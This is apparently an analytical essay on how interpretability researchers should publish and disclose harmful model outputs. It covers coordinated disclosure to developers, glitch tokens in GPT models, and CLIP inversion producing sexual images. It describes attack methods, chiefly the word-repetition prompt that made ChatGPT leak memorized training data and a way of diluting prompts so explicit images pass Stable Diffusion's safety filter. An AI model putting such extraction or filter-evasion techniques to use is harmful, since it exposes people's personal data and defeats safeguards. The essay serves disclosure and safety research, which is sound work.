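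Forum posts and personal web pages get no ethics review. Watkins published GPT-J's odd definitions on a forum, and Goh put the open_nsfw images on a web page. Readers can complain and moderators can remove a post, but only after people have seen it. The steps for protecting researchers are also harder to follow outside an institution, because someone working alone has no colleagues to check in with and no university counseling service. An independent researcher can still use the publication half of HarmCheck, which takes very little effort.

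### Distressed reviewers and vague descriptions

Kirk and colleagues use an invented review of a hate speech paper to illustrate a likely objection to printing any examples. The reviewer finds the quotations uncomfortable despite a warning, calls them distracting and useless, and wants the authors to discuss only their methods. The complaint has some merit, because reviewers can't skip the examples and still judge the paper properly. Nozza and Hovy add that people who don't want to read such material, some of whom belong to the groups it targets or have survived abuse, should not have to stay out of the field.

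But Nozza and Hovy also argue that researchers must report hate speech as severe as it is, and that euphemisms and generic descriptions can't convey its hostility. "Offensive language" could mean a mild swear word or a call for murder. As a compromise, they propose replacing only the first vowel of an offensive word with an asterisk, so that most readers can still recognize it. Heavier masking makes the word harder to recognize, especially for people reading in a second language, who may not know it and can't look it up. To make the practice consistent, they released a tool that masks and unmasks 203 words in five languages.

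Readers can't reconstruct a blurred image the way they can a word with a missing vowel, so more precise wording would help. "Not safe for work", the label used by Kazemi and colleagues, can cover anything from partial nudity to pornography. Reporting the number of images in each category would convey the severity without showing any of them, provided that someone outside the team had checked the sorting.

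An honest summary can still leave out details that readers need to interpret a result. Kazemi and colleagues looked for the words whose embeddings were closest to that of a flagged landscape, and report that several were unsuitable. They also print the list, and 9 of its 20 entries contain the ordinary word "head". The match may therefore have had less to do with sex or insults than readers would assume from the summary, but they could notice this only by seeing the entries. An appendix with a warning and masked vowels in the offensive parts would still have let them see it.

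## The view that findings should be restricted or first disclosed to the developer

Masking a slur or blurring an image protects readers but doesn't change the model, so anyone who knows how the researchers got the output can produce more of it. Some researchers therefore tell the developer first, agree on a delay before publishing so that the developer can respond, and share the most sensitive details only with people who need them.

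The best argument for this view is that researchers can still publish later if they wait, but they can't take the details back once they've published them. The people at risk in the meantime, who may be users of the model or strangers whose names or telephone numbers it reproduces, usually have no say. The developer can also do things that the researcher can't, such as blocking a prompt, warning business customers, or searching the training data for the cause. That search might also reveal a mistake in the paper before it's published. If a company looked through its images and found no link between landscapes and pornography, for example, the researcher would have to explain the flagged landscapes some other way.

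Waiting has a cost too, because users go on relying on a model without knowing about the problem. A delay is worthwhile roughly when

p × H > w × T

where p is the chance that the developer fixes the problem during the delay, H is the harm that the fix would prevent once the details are public, T is the length of the delay in days, and w is the harm per day from leaving people uninformed. Nobody can measure these quantities with any precision. But if the developer can't fix the problem, p is close to zero and the delay achieves very little.

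### Coordinated disclosure in software

The practice of telling the developer first comes from software security, where it is called coordinated disclosure. A researcher reports a flaw to the developer privately, and the two agree on a date for publication. OpenAI (2025) describes a typical version in its policy on vulnerabilities in its software. The company aims to acknowledge a report within three business days. It then checks whether the flaw is real and how serious it is, and may ask the researcher for more information. Both sides keep the details confidential while OpenAI works on a fix. Once it has a fix or an adequate workaround, they agree on a timetable for disclosure, and OpenAI credits the researcher on request. For serious flaws in software it distributes, the company also publishes an entry in the CVE list, a public catalog of numbered vulnerabilities.

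Researchers often set a deadline, commonly 90 days, after which they publish whether or not the company has fixed the flaw. Without a deadline, the company decides whether and when the public finds out. If a flaw affects several companies, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can inform them all. Many companies encourage reports by paying for valid ones through a bug bounty. Some also offer safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules.

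### Adapting the procedure to AI

Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* extends the idea to sharing between developers, who would tell each other about significant risks and the remedies they had found. Such sharing is useful partly because different models often have the same flaw. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends disclosure centers that would send reports to anyone who subscribed to a particular tag. For instance, Meta could subscribe to reports about one of its Llama models, and a government agency could subscribe to reports about cybersecurity. The proposal also includes standard report templates, rules for evaluators, and safe harbor for those who act in good faith.

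In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a working version of the reporting form. They first compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Researchers said they often didn't know where to send a report, or had to fill in several overlapping forms about the same flaw. The new form has only six required fields and can send one report to many developers, databases and security agencies. It doesn't store the report, so the researcher decides who receives it.

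The first three questions on the form are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves sexual material depicting children. If the answer to the last is yes, the form stops the submission and directs the researcher to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal.

The most useful change for interpretability is the broad definition of a flaw. Drawing on their proposal from the previous year, Longpre and colleagues include any conditions or behavior that could violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A neuron that links a religion to terrorism would fit that definition, even though it is not a security vulnerability. The recipient of such a report might still not act on it.

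### What companies accept

Most companies designed their reporting programs for security flaws. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI companies and found that 36 percent had no public channel for reports. Only 18 percent mentioned AI-specific problems. Among the policies that did, harmful or insecure output was in scope 10 times and out of scope 12 times. The reasons for excluding AI problems included that the behavior was expected, had no demonstrable effect on security, or could not be reproduced reliably. OpenAI's reason was that such problems "cannot be fixed directly".

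OpenAI's software policy excludes a model's behavior and content. In March 2026 the company opened a separate bounty for safety problems, mainly AI agents that attackers can hijack, leaks of proprietary information, and abuse of accounts. The program won't reward, for example, a report that a model uses rude language (OpenAI, 2026). It may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". It would be hard to show that an offensive association inside a model meets the second condition, because the remedy might be to retrain the model. The announcement doesn't mention training data, though a researcher could perhaps argue that recovering it exposes proprietary information. OpenAI does pay for one kind of content problem through a private program, which in July 2026 offered $50,000 for a universal method of defeating the company's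 biology safeguards.

Researchers can instead report offensive output to OpenAI through a content-reporting form. Of the four developer channels that Longpre and colleagues compared, this was the only one with no provision for sharing reports with other organizations or for public disclosure. A researcher who used it would notify OpenAI, but any steps after that would be uncoordinated.

Anthropic's bounty policy, published in May 2026, likewise excludes harmful content, hallucinations, and attempts to get around safeguards. The policy gives an email address for such reports. The company's transparency page, updated that July, gives a different one and says researchers can also raise concerns informally. Longpre and colleagues say that multiple addresses of this kind cause confusion.

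Google directs reports of content problems to the feedback buttons in its products. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) explain in *How we’re securing the AI frontier* that the buttons record the model version and context, which the company's safety teams need for "long-term, model-wide safety training". That is sensible for a chatbot's answer, but someone who has found a troubling feature or an odd region of embedding space may have no answer to attach feedback to. The bug bounty program that Google launched in October 2025 does cover leaks of sensitive information, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*.

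Its predecessor, Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, was more specific about training data. Recovering training examples word for word was in scope if they contained sensitive, non-public information, but not if they were public or harmless. Pornographic text from an open website would therefore not have qualified, even though it would have been good evidence of dataset contamination.

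### The glitch tokens

In early 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins were adapting feature visualization, an interpretability method, to language models. Their tool searched for the prompt most likely to produce a chosen word. As part of this work, they clustered the token embeddings of two open models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, and looked up the token nearest each cluster's center. The same few odd strings kept appearing, including scraps of website code and what turned out to be usernames. These tokens were among the closest to the average embedding.

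GPT-3, a closed model, used the same tokens, so Rumbelow and Watkins prompted it to repeat the strings, which it often failed to do. Depending on the string, it output a complaint that it couldn't hear, an unrelated word, spelled-out nonsense or an insult to the user, once with an expletive. Tokens that cause such odd behavior are now called glitch tokens. The program that divides text into tokens had given each of these strings its own token, but the strings were rare or absent in the model's training data, so it hadn't learned how to handle them.

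Rumbelow and Watkins described all this in a public forum post on February 5, 2023, and don't appear to have told OpenAI beforehand. By February 14, they had noted that ChatGPT seemed to have been patched, although the GPT-3 models that OpenAI offered to developers still showed the behavior. Given the timing, the post probably prompted the change. Later models seem to show little or none of the behavior.

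Publishing at once did little harm, since the worst that happened to someone who typed a glitch token was a rude reply. It also let readers trace many of the tokens to a file of usernames on a code-sharing site and explain why GPT-2 and GPT-3 treated them differently. Private notice would have delayed the correction of one reader's result. That reader told GPT-3 that a list of the tokens was a coded language and asked what its inventor was like, and the model described a powerful being that could spread its code across the universe. Given the same prompt without any tokens, it described a sentient being striving to fulfill its purpose, so the tokens had little to do with the answer.

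Some of the usernames belonged to real people, and at least one of them joined the discussion. Telling OpenAI first would not have warned them. Coordinated disclosure takes place between the finder and the developer, and OpenAI's policy has no step for informing other people a finding concerns.

### ChatGPT's training data

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, notified the developer before publishing. Their probing method required no access to the model's internals. They asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever, and after a few hundred repetitions it produced other text, some of which it had memorized during training. To identify the memorized parts, the researchers compared the output with nine terabytes of public internet text and counted only matches of at least 50 tokens in a row.

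The researchers recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages with $200 worth of queries. Some contained personal details, from dozens of people in total. Others were sexually explicit, especially when the repeated word was itself unsuitable. The passages were much stronger evidence about training data than a strange image or an insult, because the researchers could match the text to a source.

According to the researchers' account, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, one of them noticed the odd behavior on July 11, 2023, while working on another paper, but the team didn't realize until July 31 that the model was reciting its training data. They sent OpenAI a draft on August 30 and published on November 28, 90 days later. They also sent early drafts to the creators of the open models they had studied.

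Apart from the delay, the team held back very little. The paper includes the prompt, a complete transcript and the 100 longest passages. The trick was not entirely secret during the delay, because other people had posted about it in early August without realizing where the text came from. The team mainly kept quiet about what the trick meant. ChatGPT's users did not learn that the model could reveal personal details from its training data until 120 days after the team discovered the leak.

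The notice had some effect. When reporters tried the prompt at the time of publication, ChatGPT refused it, according to 404 Media's *Google Researchers’ Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data*, so readers of the paper could no longer simply copy the prompt to collect strangers' contact details. But the researchers warned that blocking one prompt did not fix the vulnerability, which was that the model had memorized training data and could be made to output it. Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) confirmed this in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, where they used two new attacks to recover thousands of training examples from popular closed models.

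Notifying OpenAI first was more appropriate here than for the glitch tokens, because the potential harm to third parties was greater and OpenAI could at least block the easiest method. Some delay in publishing is justified when personal details are at risk, even if the fix is partial, but not when a model only gives rude replies to nonsense strings.

### Limited access and missing links

A researcher can also publish a finding but restrict the material behind it. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025), a study of weaknesses in language models, makes its method, scoring rules and cleaned-up prompts public, but restricts the full transcripts to affected companies and, in confidence, peer reviewers. The researchers can also give both groups a cryptographic commitment, a short code computed from the files that would no longer match if anyone altered them. Auditors can then confirm that everyone received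 the same archive. They can't use the code to check whether the researchers left out inconvenient outputs when they created the archive.

The mildest restriction is to name a finding without linking to it. In *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images*, Daujotas (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder on a CLIP model's embeddings of 1.4 million images. Daujotas reported finding features for nudity, kink, and sickness and injury, "which we won't link here". But readers can still look for these features, because the post links to a public library of more than 50,000 features and to a page where visitors can steer images with them. The autoencoder's weights are also public.

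Leaving out the links therefore spares people who only want to read the post, but it doesn't restrict access. It is a little more cautious than what Goh and colleagues did, since they linked their article's neurons to a public catalog. The open library also let readers find problems that the post hadn't mentioned. One visitor found a feature for what seemed to be casual photographs of transgender women in nice dresses, which the labeling model had called "Harmful stereotypes". The visitor couldn't have found this mistake if Daujotas had hidden every feature with an alarming label.

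### Where the comparison with software fails

A programmer can often repair a software flaw by changing a few lines of code and sending users an update. Contaminated training data is much harder to fix because the developer has to find and remove the unwanted material and retrain the model, or train the existing model further to suppress what it learned. Ninety days may be long enough to block a prompt or add a filter, but there is no reason to expect it to be long enough for either of these repairs. A researcher who waits for a complete repair may have to wait until the company retires the model.

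Even a quick fix to an open model doesn't reach the copies that people have already downloaded. OpenAI, for example, can't recall the CLIP weights it released in 2021. This matters for interpretability because outsiders can use feature visualization and model inversion only on models whose weights they have, which the developer usually can no longer fix. People who can study a closed model's internals mostly work for its developer or with its permission, so they hardly need a procedure for contacting it.

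Notifying the developer can still be useful when a model is open. The developer might add a warning to the download page, withdraw a contaminated dataset or clean the data for the next version. None of this requires the researcher to delay publication for long. A delay is easier to justify when work on an open model exposes a flaw in a closed one, as the glitch tokens did, because the closed model's developer can change the model for everyone at once.

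A quick patch can also prevent others from reproducing a finding. After OpenAI changed ChatGPT, nobody could repeat the glitch-token experiments or the word-repetition attack on the version the researchers had used, so readers had to rely on saved transcripts. Researchers should save complete outputs before they notify a developer, and ideally have an independent person reproduce the result before the developer changes anything.

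Secrecy may also benefit the developer more than the public. An embarrassing association in a model can damage a company's reputation even if no attacker could use it, so the company has reason to prefer late disclosure or none. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors whose models may have the same flaw. Private notice also doesn't guarantee a response. Piao and colleagues recount that an earlier team reported a way to disrupt commercial language systems with a single invisible character but heard little back, and most of the companies didn't fix the problem at the time.

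The terms of disclosure therefore matter as much as the decision to give notice. Anthropic states that it supports researchers' right to publish, but its bounty policy asks them not to reveal even the existence of a vulnerability until the company confirms in writing that they may. The policy itself sets no deadline for that confirmation. It is also unclear whether the request applies to harmful content, which the program excludes. OpenAI's software policy makes discussion of a disclosure date depend on a fix or a sufficient workaround, and some problems with training data may never have either. Nasr and colleagues avoided this difficulty by allowing a fixed 90 days. A researcher with an offensive but harmless finding could set a much shorter period, just long enough for the developer to check the facts and reply.

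## What harmful images show about a vision model's training data

If OpenAI had received a private report about the flagged landscape, it could have checked whether CLIP's training data contained sexual images that might explain the output. Outsiders can't check, because the company never released the data. Kazemi and colleagues inferred from their images that the dataset "is not carefully curated" and probably contains a lot of sexual material. Much of the case for publishing harmful images depends on such inferences. If the inference doesn't hold, the images may still show something about the model, but they are much weaker evidence about its data.

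### The CLIP inversion experiment

CLIP consists of an image encoder V and a text encoder T, which produce its embeddings of pictures and captions. Training moves each image's embedding closer to that of its own caption and away from those of the other captions in the same batch. CLIP has no component for drawing, so Kazemi and colleagues used model inversion to search for the image x that would

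maximize cos(V(A(x)), T(p)) + Reg(x)

Here p is the prompt, Reg is the regularizer, and A is an augmentation, a random change the program makes to the image before passing it to CLIP.

The augmentations rotated the image by up to 30 degrees, shifted it by up to a tenth of its size, rescaled it to between 70 and 120 percent, and varied its brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. Half the time the program also added random noise. At each step it worked on several differently altered copies. The resolution was 64 pixels for the first 900 steps, 128 until step 1,800, and 224 for the remaining 1,600, which let broad shapes form before fine detail.

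The method can produce recognizable pictures of things that nobody has photographed. Given a prompt describing a panda as a mad scientist mixing sparkling chemicals, it produced an image that fits the description, although CLIP had presumably learned about pandas and laboratories from separate pictures. Likewise, an explicit picture of a named person doesn't show that the training data contained such a picture, because the search could have combined the person's face with nudity from pictures of other people.

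### The celebrity names

Kazemi and colleagues made 100 images from each of nine celebrity names with each of three models. The models share the ViT-B/16 design but have different training data. One is OpenAI's own. The other two come from OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, and were trained on open datasets of captioned web images, one on LAION-400M (about 400 million images) and the other on LAION-2B (about 2 billion). The table shows how many of the 100 images the safety checker flagged for each name.

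| Training data | Five women: average (range) | Four men: average (range) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's private data | 66 (9–94) | 14 (7–22) |
| LAION-2B | 17 (6–43) | 10.5 (1–25) |
| LAION-400M | 37 (20–53) | 11 (3–19) |

The gap between women and men is clearest for LAION-400M, where every woman's count was higher than every man's. If gender made no difference, that would happen once in 126 times. With OpenAI's model, four of the women had counts between 60 and 94, far above any of the men, but the fifth had only 9. The researchers misspelled her name in their table. If the prompt contained the same mistake, OpenAI's model may not have fully recognized the name, although the LAION-400M model produced 50 flagged images from the same prompt. With LAION-2B, the gap depends on one woman, whose count was 43. The other four averaged 10.75, almost the same as the men.

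The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that two of the three models link these women's names to whatever the checker detects. Nine names are too few to estimate how strong the link is for women in general, and the researchers do not explain how they chose them. They also did not test the names of people who aren't famous, or the phrase "a woman", so it is unclear whether fame affects the result.

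Kazemi and colleagues also ran a simpler test, in which they searched a list of 11,913 words for those with embeddings closest to each of several names. Many of the closest words for one woman were sexual, whereas the lists for two men contained far fewer such words. The test used no images or safety checker, so it is arguably better evidence of a sexual association than the flagged images are.

Inferring the training data from these neighbors still needs care. About 1,900 of the words came only from lists of obscenities, insults and body parts, so any long list of neighbors would include some by chance. For another woman, many of the offensive neighbors began with the same two letters as her name, which suggests that CLIP was responding partly to spelling. The first woman's neighbors also included dozens of other women's first names, so her name may have been close to sexual words because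 CLIP associates women in general with them, not because of captions about her.

### The students and the nurses

For the gender tests, Kazemi and colleagues inverted prompts about people's jobs and status, then had a different CLIP model classify each image as a man or a woman. It classified 98 of 100 images of "a successful student in university" as men. When the prompt specified a male or female student, the classification matched the prompt for nearly all the images, so the classifier could evidently distinguish men from women. Some of the images of female students showed underwear or partial nudity, which the prompt had not mentioned.

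The model seems to produce men by default, except for jobs that people strongly associate with women. The other prompts suggest that this explains the result better than a link between men and success does. The classifier also labeled 96 of 100 images of a criminal as men, along with 97 of a person with a low-paying job and 96 of a person with a high-paying one. It labeled every nurse, kindergarten teacher and midwife a woman, and nearly every firefighter, construction worker and mechanic a man.

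Inversion looks for the best match to a prompt, not a typical example, so the figure of 98 doesn't mean that 98 percent of the students in the training pictures were men. If pictures of men match "student" only slightly better than pictures of women do, the search may move toward a man from almost every starting point, so a small imbalance in the data can lead to men in nearly all the output images. The same applies to the celebrity names. A count of 94 flagged images measures how reliably the search arrives at that kind of image, and is very weak evidence of how many such pictures were in the data.

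### The landscape prompt

The prompts about celebrities and students involve people. Kazemi and colleagues also got flagged images from the landscape prompt and "The map of the African continent," which don't, and from a prompt about a scientist doing groundbreaking research. They report the number of attempts only for the landscape prompt, which produced flagged images in all three. A prompt that produces flagged images 37 percent of the time would do so in three out of three attempts with a probability of about 5 percent (0.37³ ≈ 0.05), so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 37 to 100 percent.

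The researchers suspected that the phrase was close to sexual language in CLIP's embedding space. But the 20 words nearest to it were all innocent, such as "scenic", "peaceful" and "mountains", while most of the 20 words nearest to the inverted image were offensive. So the problem arose somewhere in the search for a matching picture, not in the embedding of the phrase.

The second list is also strange because none of the 20 words nearest to the image is "landscape" or a related word, even though the search had been pushing the image toward the phrase "A beautiful landscape". Kazemi and colleagues do not comment on this. They also did not list the words nearest to an ordinary landscape photograph, which would have shown whether the inverted image was unusual. Without that comparison, the list is a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't establish that the image was sexual.

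### How the safety checker scores an image

The safety checker came with Stable Diffusion, an open image generator that Stability AI released in 2022. Its developers published the code but did not document how the checker worked or which concepts it blocked. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked out both from the code.

The checker runs an image x through the image encoder E of a CLIP model and compares the result with 17 stored text embeddings, c₁ to c₁₇. It flags the image if, for any one of them,

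cos(E(x), cᵢ) > tᵢ

where tᵢ is that concept's threshold, which lies between 0.18 and 0.22. The checker also stores three embeddings of phrases for young children. If an image is close to one of these, the checker lowers the other thresholds slightly, by 0.01, so that it flags sexual content more readily.

The developers had released the embeddings but not the words behind them. Rando and colleagues identified 15 of the 17 concepts by embedding thousands of common and obscene words and looking for exact matches. All 17 concern nudity or sex, so the checker ignores violence. A flag in the inversion experiment can therefore only mean that an image scored as sexual.

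The checker misses some explicit images and blocks some that aren't explicit. When Rando and colleagues added a billboard and a street to a prompt for a nude man, the explicit images passed the checker about half the time, because the extra details diluted the sexual part of the embedding. The checker also blocked 8 of 15 images of a well-known politician jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, though none was explicit. It blocked none when they replaced the politician with another politician, an actor, "a man" or "a woman". It also matched abstract images to sexual concepts, an error especially relevant to inverted images, which often contain strange textures and shapes.

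### Whether the checker can judge images made with CLIP

The way the two procedures work gives good reason to doubt that the checker classifies inverted images accurately, but neither Kazemi and colleagues nor Rando and colleagues tested this.

The checker's encoder is OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14, a larger relative of the OpenAI model in the inversion experiment. The two presumably learned from the same or very similar data, so they may share mistaken associations. If both wrongly associate a certain smooth, skin-colored texture with nudity, the search could add that texture to a picture because it slightly improves the match, and the checker would then flag the picture because of it. An independent checker would be less likely to make the same mistake.

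The checker's closer relation to OpenAI's model could also distort the comparison between models. The checker flagged 43 percent of the images from OpenAI's model, 25 percent of those from the LAION-400M model and 14 percent of those from the LAION-2B model. The relation may explain some of the difference between OpenAI's model and the other two, but it can't explain the difference between the two LAION models.

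A second problem is the modality gap. CLIP's text and image embeddings occupy slightly different regions of the shared space, so even a photograph that fits its caption perfectly has an embedding some distance from the caption's. D'Orazio, Briglia and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Inversion Turns CLIP into a Decoder*, explain that pushing an image directly toward a text embedding often produces artifacts and unrealistic pictures. They compared several inversion methods on ordinary captions. Images made with the method of Kazemi and colleagues had an average similarity to their captions of 61.4 on a scale where 100 is a perfect match, against 38.6 for the newer method. But they were much less realistic, scoring 140.1 against 72.5 on a standard measure of distance from real photographs, where lower is better. D'Orazio and colleagues attribute the high similarity to overfitting, meaning that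 the search raises CLIP's score without producing a better picture.

An image that has moved that far toward the text region may have become more similar to all text, including the checker's sexual concepts. With thresholds of around 0.2, a small general increase could trigger a flag. Researchers could test this by measuring the flagged landscape's similarity to unrelated words such as "bicycle" and "invoice". If these scores were also unusually high, the flag would mean very little.

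The 20 words nearest to the inverted landscape somewhat support this suspicion. Most are rare compound insults, and none is among the checker's 17 concepts, although the word list should have contained most of the single-word ones. An image of nudity ought to be closer to "nude" than to an obscure insult. The evidence isn't decisive, because the list probably came from the smaller CLIP model, whose embeddings differ from the checker's.

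Still, the checker's errors can't explain everything. A general increase in similarity would affect men's names as much as women's, so it doesn't account for the gap between averages of 66 and 14. A crude tendency to flag women doesn't fit well either, because the checker passed ordinary generated pictures of women in swimsuits. Kazemi and colleagues looked at some of the images and describe partial nudity, so at least some of what the search produced was sexual. It is still unknown how many flags were false. Two people could estimate this by sorting a random sample of flagged and unflagged images, and a sample of 100 or so would expose them to far less than the full set of 2,700.

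### Testing the claim of poor curation

The developers' descriptions of their data are difficult to reconcile with the flagged counts. OpenAI's *Model Card* for CLIP says that the company crawled only websites with policies against excessively violent and adult images, and that this allowed it to filter out such content. A website's policy doesn't remove every offending picture, and OpenAI gives no figures on how well this worked. By contrast, LAION's *Model Card for CLIP ViT-B/16*, which describes a model of the same design trained on LAION-2B, calls the dataset "uncurated" and warns that its links may lead to disturbing content.

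The LAION-2B model produced a third as many flagged images as OpenAI's, though it should have produced more if flagged images were a good measure of curation. Kazemi and colleagues still read their comparison as support for better curation, noting that auditors had already found explicit images in LAION-400M, whose model was flagged more often than LAION-2B's. Curation would explain these results only if LAION-2B were much cleaner, and the paper offers no evidence that it was.

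One can state more precisely what the inference requires. Let C be the hypothesis that the training data contained sexual images, and F the observation that a harmless prompt produced a flagged image. Then

odds of C after seeing F = odds of C before × P(F given C) / P(F given not C)

The last term is the chance that a model trained without sexual material produces a flagged image. Measuring it would require training a CLIP model on thoroughly cleaned data, inverting the same prompts and running the same checker. If the clean model produced flagged images nearly as often as the original, the ratio would be close to one and the flags would be almost no evidence of sexual material in the original's training data. None of the studies discussed here includes this test.

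A collection of 400 million pictures from the web would almost certainly contain some sexual ones, even after filtering by website. The flagged images therefore add little evidence that OpenAI's data contained such material. They could add more evidence that it contained a considerable amount, but the counts don't measure how much there was. The conclusion that the data was poorly curated has even less support, since even a careful filter misses something in a dataset of that size.

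Kazemi and colleagues acknowledge that people don't normally use CLIP to generate pictures, and that behavior seen during inversion may not appear when CLIP sorts or searches images. They argue that the biases still matter because image generators such as Stable Diffusion use CLIP's text encoder. That is a good reason for developers to test their generators, but it doesn't depend on how the association got into CLIP.

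### Audits of the LAION data

Because LAION's datasets are public, researchers can look for harmful material in the data itself. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe audited LAION-400M soon after its release in *Multimodal datasets* (2021). They first used an online search tool and found that harmless queries, including words for female relatives and for nationalities, returned pornographic images and depictions of rape.

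The researchers recognized that the search tool might have caused this, since it used CLIP to match words with pictures, so they searched the captions directly. Of 34,516 entries whose captions contained "Desi", a word for people of South Asian origin, 34 percent also had a sexual term in the caption or web address. The figures were 28 percent for "Latina" and 16 percent for "Nun". The list of sexual terms included "hot" and "adult", which have innocent uses, so the percentages are probably somewhat too high, but anyone with the dataset can check the entries.

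LAION had estimated that less than 1 percent of the images were unsuitable. Both figures could be roughly right, because sexual material can be rare overall and still common among pictures of particular groups. A model learns what tends to accompany a word, so inverting it with a woman's name as the prompt might produce sexual images even if only a tiny share of the dataset is sexual. High counts for certain prompts would then reflect a concentration of sexual material around those words, which requires a different kind of cleaning than a large total would.

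LAION used CLIP to label unsuitable images, and such labels can be unreliable. Of the 11,782 "Desi" entries that contained a sexual term, CLIP labeled only 164 as unsuitable and 9,327 as unlikely to be unsuitable. Either the list of terms was far too broad or CLIP missed many unsuitable images, so at least one of these automatic methods was badly wrong.

Birhane and colleagues also found harmless pictures whose captions described them correctly but included offensive or sexual terms. Such captions might help explain the landscape, because they could have linked scenery to sexual material, although nobody has shown that this happened in OpenAI's data.

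The audit also gives reason to doubt that the three models in the inversion experiment provide independent evidence. LAION used OpenAI's CLIP to choose its data, keeping a picture only if its embedding and its caption's had a similarity of at least 0.3. Birhane and colleagues tested this rule with a photograph of a female astronaut. An accurate description scored 0.28 and one that called her a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit scored 0.31, so the rule would have rejected the accurate caption and kept the sexist one. Models trained on LAION's data may therefore have inherited some of the OpenAI model's associations through the filter.

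Birhane and colleagues drew a conclusion about OpenAI's data from interpretability images, as Kazemi's team did three years later. They cited a CLIP neuron in OpenAI's public catalog as a sign that pornographic samples "might not have been filtered out". Their wording was more cautious than that of Kazemi's team and better suited to what such an image can establish.

Birhane and others later compared LAION-400M with LAION-2B. An early version of that work, *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), describes random samples of 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B. A language classifier estimated the probability that each caption was hateful, targeted or aggressive. The final audit, *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023), reports the share of captions above a given probability. That share was higher in LAION-2B at every cutoff the researchers chose. Kazemi and colleagues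 give the increase as 12 percent. The auditors suggest that LAION may have drawn on lower-quality parts of the web archive as it expanded. LAION had also lowered its similarity threshold from 0.3 to 0.28.

The audit found more hateful text in LAION-2B, while the inversions produced fewer flagged images from the model trained on it. These results are compatible because the audit result concerns hateful captions and the inversion result concerns sexual pictures. Treating flagged inversions as a general score for a dataset's quality is therefore risky. Directly counting sexual images in random samples from both datasets would be a much better comparison.

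Audits also have limits, because they depend on classifiers or word lists to search collections too large for anyone to view. Their main advantage is that someone can trace a disputed result to a particular picture and caption. This kind of direct examination, rather than model inversion, uncovered child abuse images in LAION-5B. For a closed dataset like OpenAI's, an inversion can at most suggest what an auditor with access should look for.

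### Later work on inversion and removal

Inversion methods have improved since 2024. D'Orazio and colleagues adjust a small network that calculates the color at each position, rather than adjusting the pixels directly, and work from coarse structure to fine detail. The search starts from a blurred picture whose caption resembles the prompt. To reduce the modality gap, they find the rotation that best aligns nearby captions with their pictures and apply it to the prompt's embedding. They also keep the result close to a few real photographs.

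These changes should make it less likely that an odd texture triggers the checker, but they also make it harder to infer anything about training data. The starting picture and the reference photographs come from a selected part of LAION-5B, so a sexual detail might come from them and not from CLIP, as with an image generator. A variant that starts from random values rules out the starting picture as a source. D'Orazio and colleagues give no counts of flagged images for either version. They write that their generator inherits CLIP's known biases, and that in preliminary experiments Safe-CLIP, a version of CLIP that other researchers had trained to avoid unsafe content, blocked harmful output. This suggests that harmful output still occurs, but it doesn't show how often harmless prompts cause it.

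Another approach looks for sexual concepts without generating any images. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, examined the weights of a CLIP model trained on LAION-2B. They took attention heads, the components that move information between parts of an image, and split each one's weight matrix W as

W = UΣVᵀ

Singular value decomposition separates what an attention head does into directions, each with a number in the matrix Σ for its strength. Researchers described each direction with a few words from a large vocabulary, such as words for shades of red. They found the directions for sexual and violent concepts and suppressed them.

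The method spares researchers from looking at explicit pictures and avoids the risk that a search will leave the normal range of images, but it barely worked as a repair. When Gentile and colleagues searched with unsafe captions, the corresponding safe picture appeared among the first ten results 29.3 percent of the time before the edit and 29.5 percent after it. For searches with unsafe pictures, the figure rose from 38.9 to 40.4 percent. Safe-CLIP scored 46.3 and 62.3 percent on the same two tests, although it started from a different CLIP model and did worse on safe searches. The small gains suggest that the model encodes sexual content well beyond the few directions they suppressed, but they don't show which training pictures it learned that content from.

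Developers can also leave CLIP unchanged and add a better filter. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) adds a small network that adjusts CLIP's text embeddings, then compares a prompt with sets of harmless and harmful concepts instead of checking one harmful concept at a time. It checks prompts, so it wouldn't have caught the landscape. But a checker for inverted images could use the same comparison and flag an image only if it was closer to sexual concepts than to harmless ones.

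None of these papers repeats the flagged counts on a newer model, so on this evidence the finding still rests on the three models that Kazemi's team tested. The new inversion study evaluated the old and new methods on a benchmark of 10,000 everyday captions, but it didn't run a safety checker on the resulting images, which would have shown how often ordinary prompts produce flagged results. A future study could report this without printing any images. It would need to publish the flag rate for every prompt, each image's similarity to the checker's concepts and to a set of neutral words, and the results of having people sort a random sample.

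## What harmful text and tokens show about a language model's training data

Text is easier to trace to a source than images are. A passage from a language model may appear word for word on a web page, as Nasr and colleagues showed with ChatGPT, whereas an image that a search builds from noise rarely matches any photograph. But interpretability tools rarely produce copied passages. They produce strange definitions or find offensive phrases in a model's vocabulary, the list of tokens it uses, so researchers have to infer what the training data contained.

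### Sexual definitions from GPT-J

When Watkins had GPT-J define random points in its embedding space, most definitions were bland ones about groups or small objects. But for one point, at a distance of 5 from the average embedding, GPT-J defined a woman by her sexual history. Watkins then sampled 100 random points at each of nine distances around that point. Many of their definitions were sexual and degrading to women, and some involved sexual violence. Sexual and reproductive themes were also prominent among GPT-J's most likely definitions of the average embedding itself.

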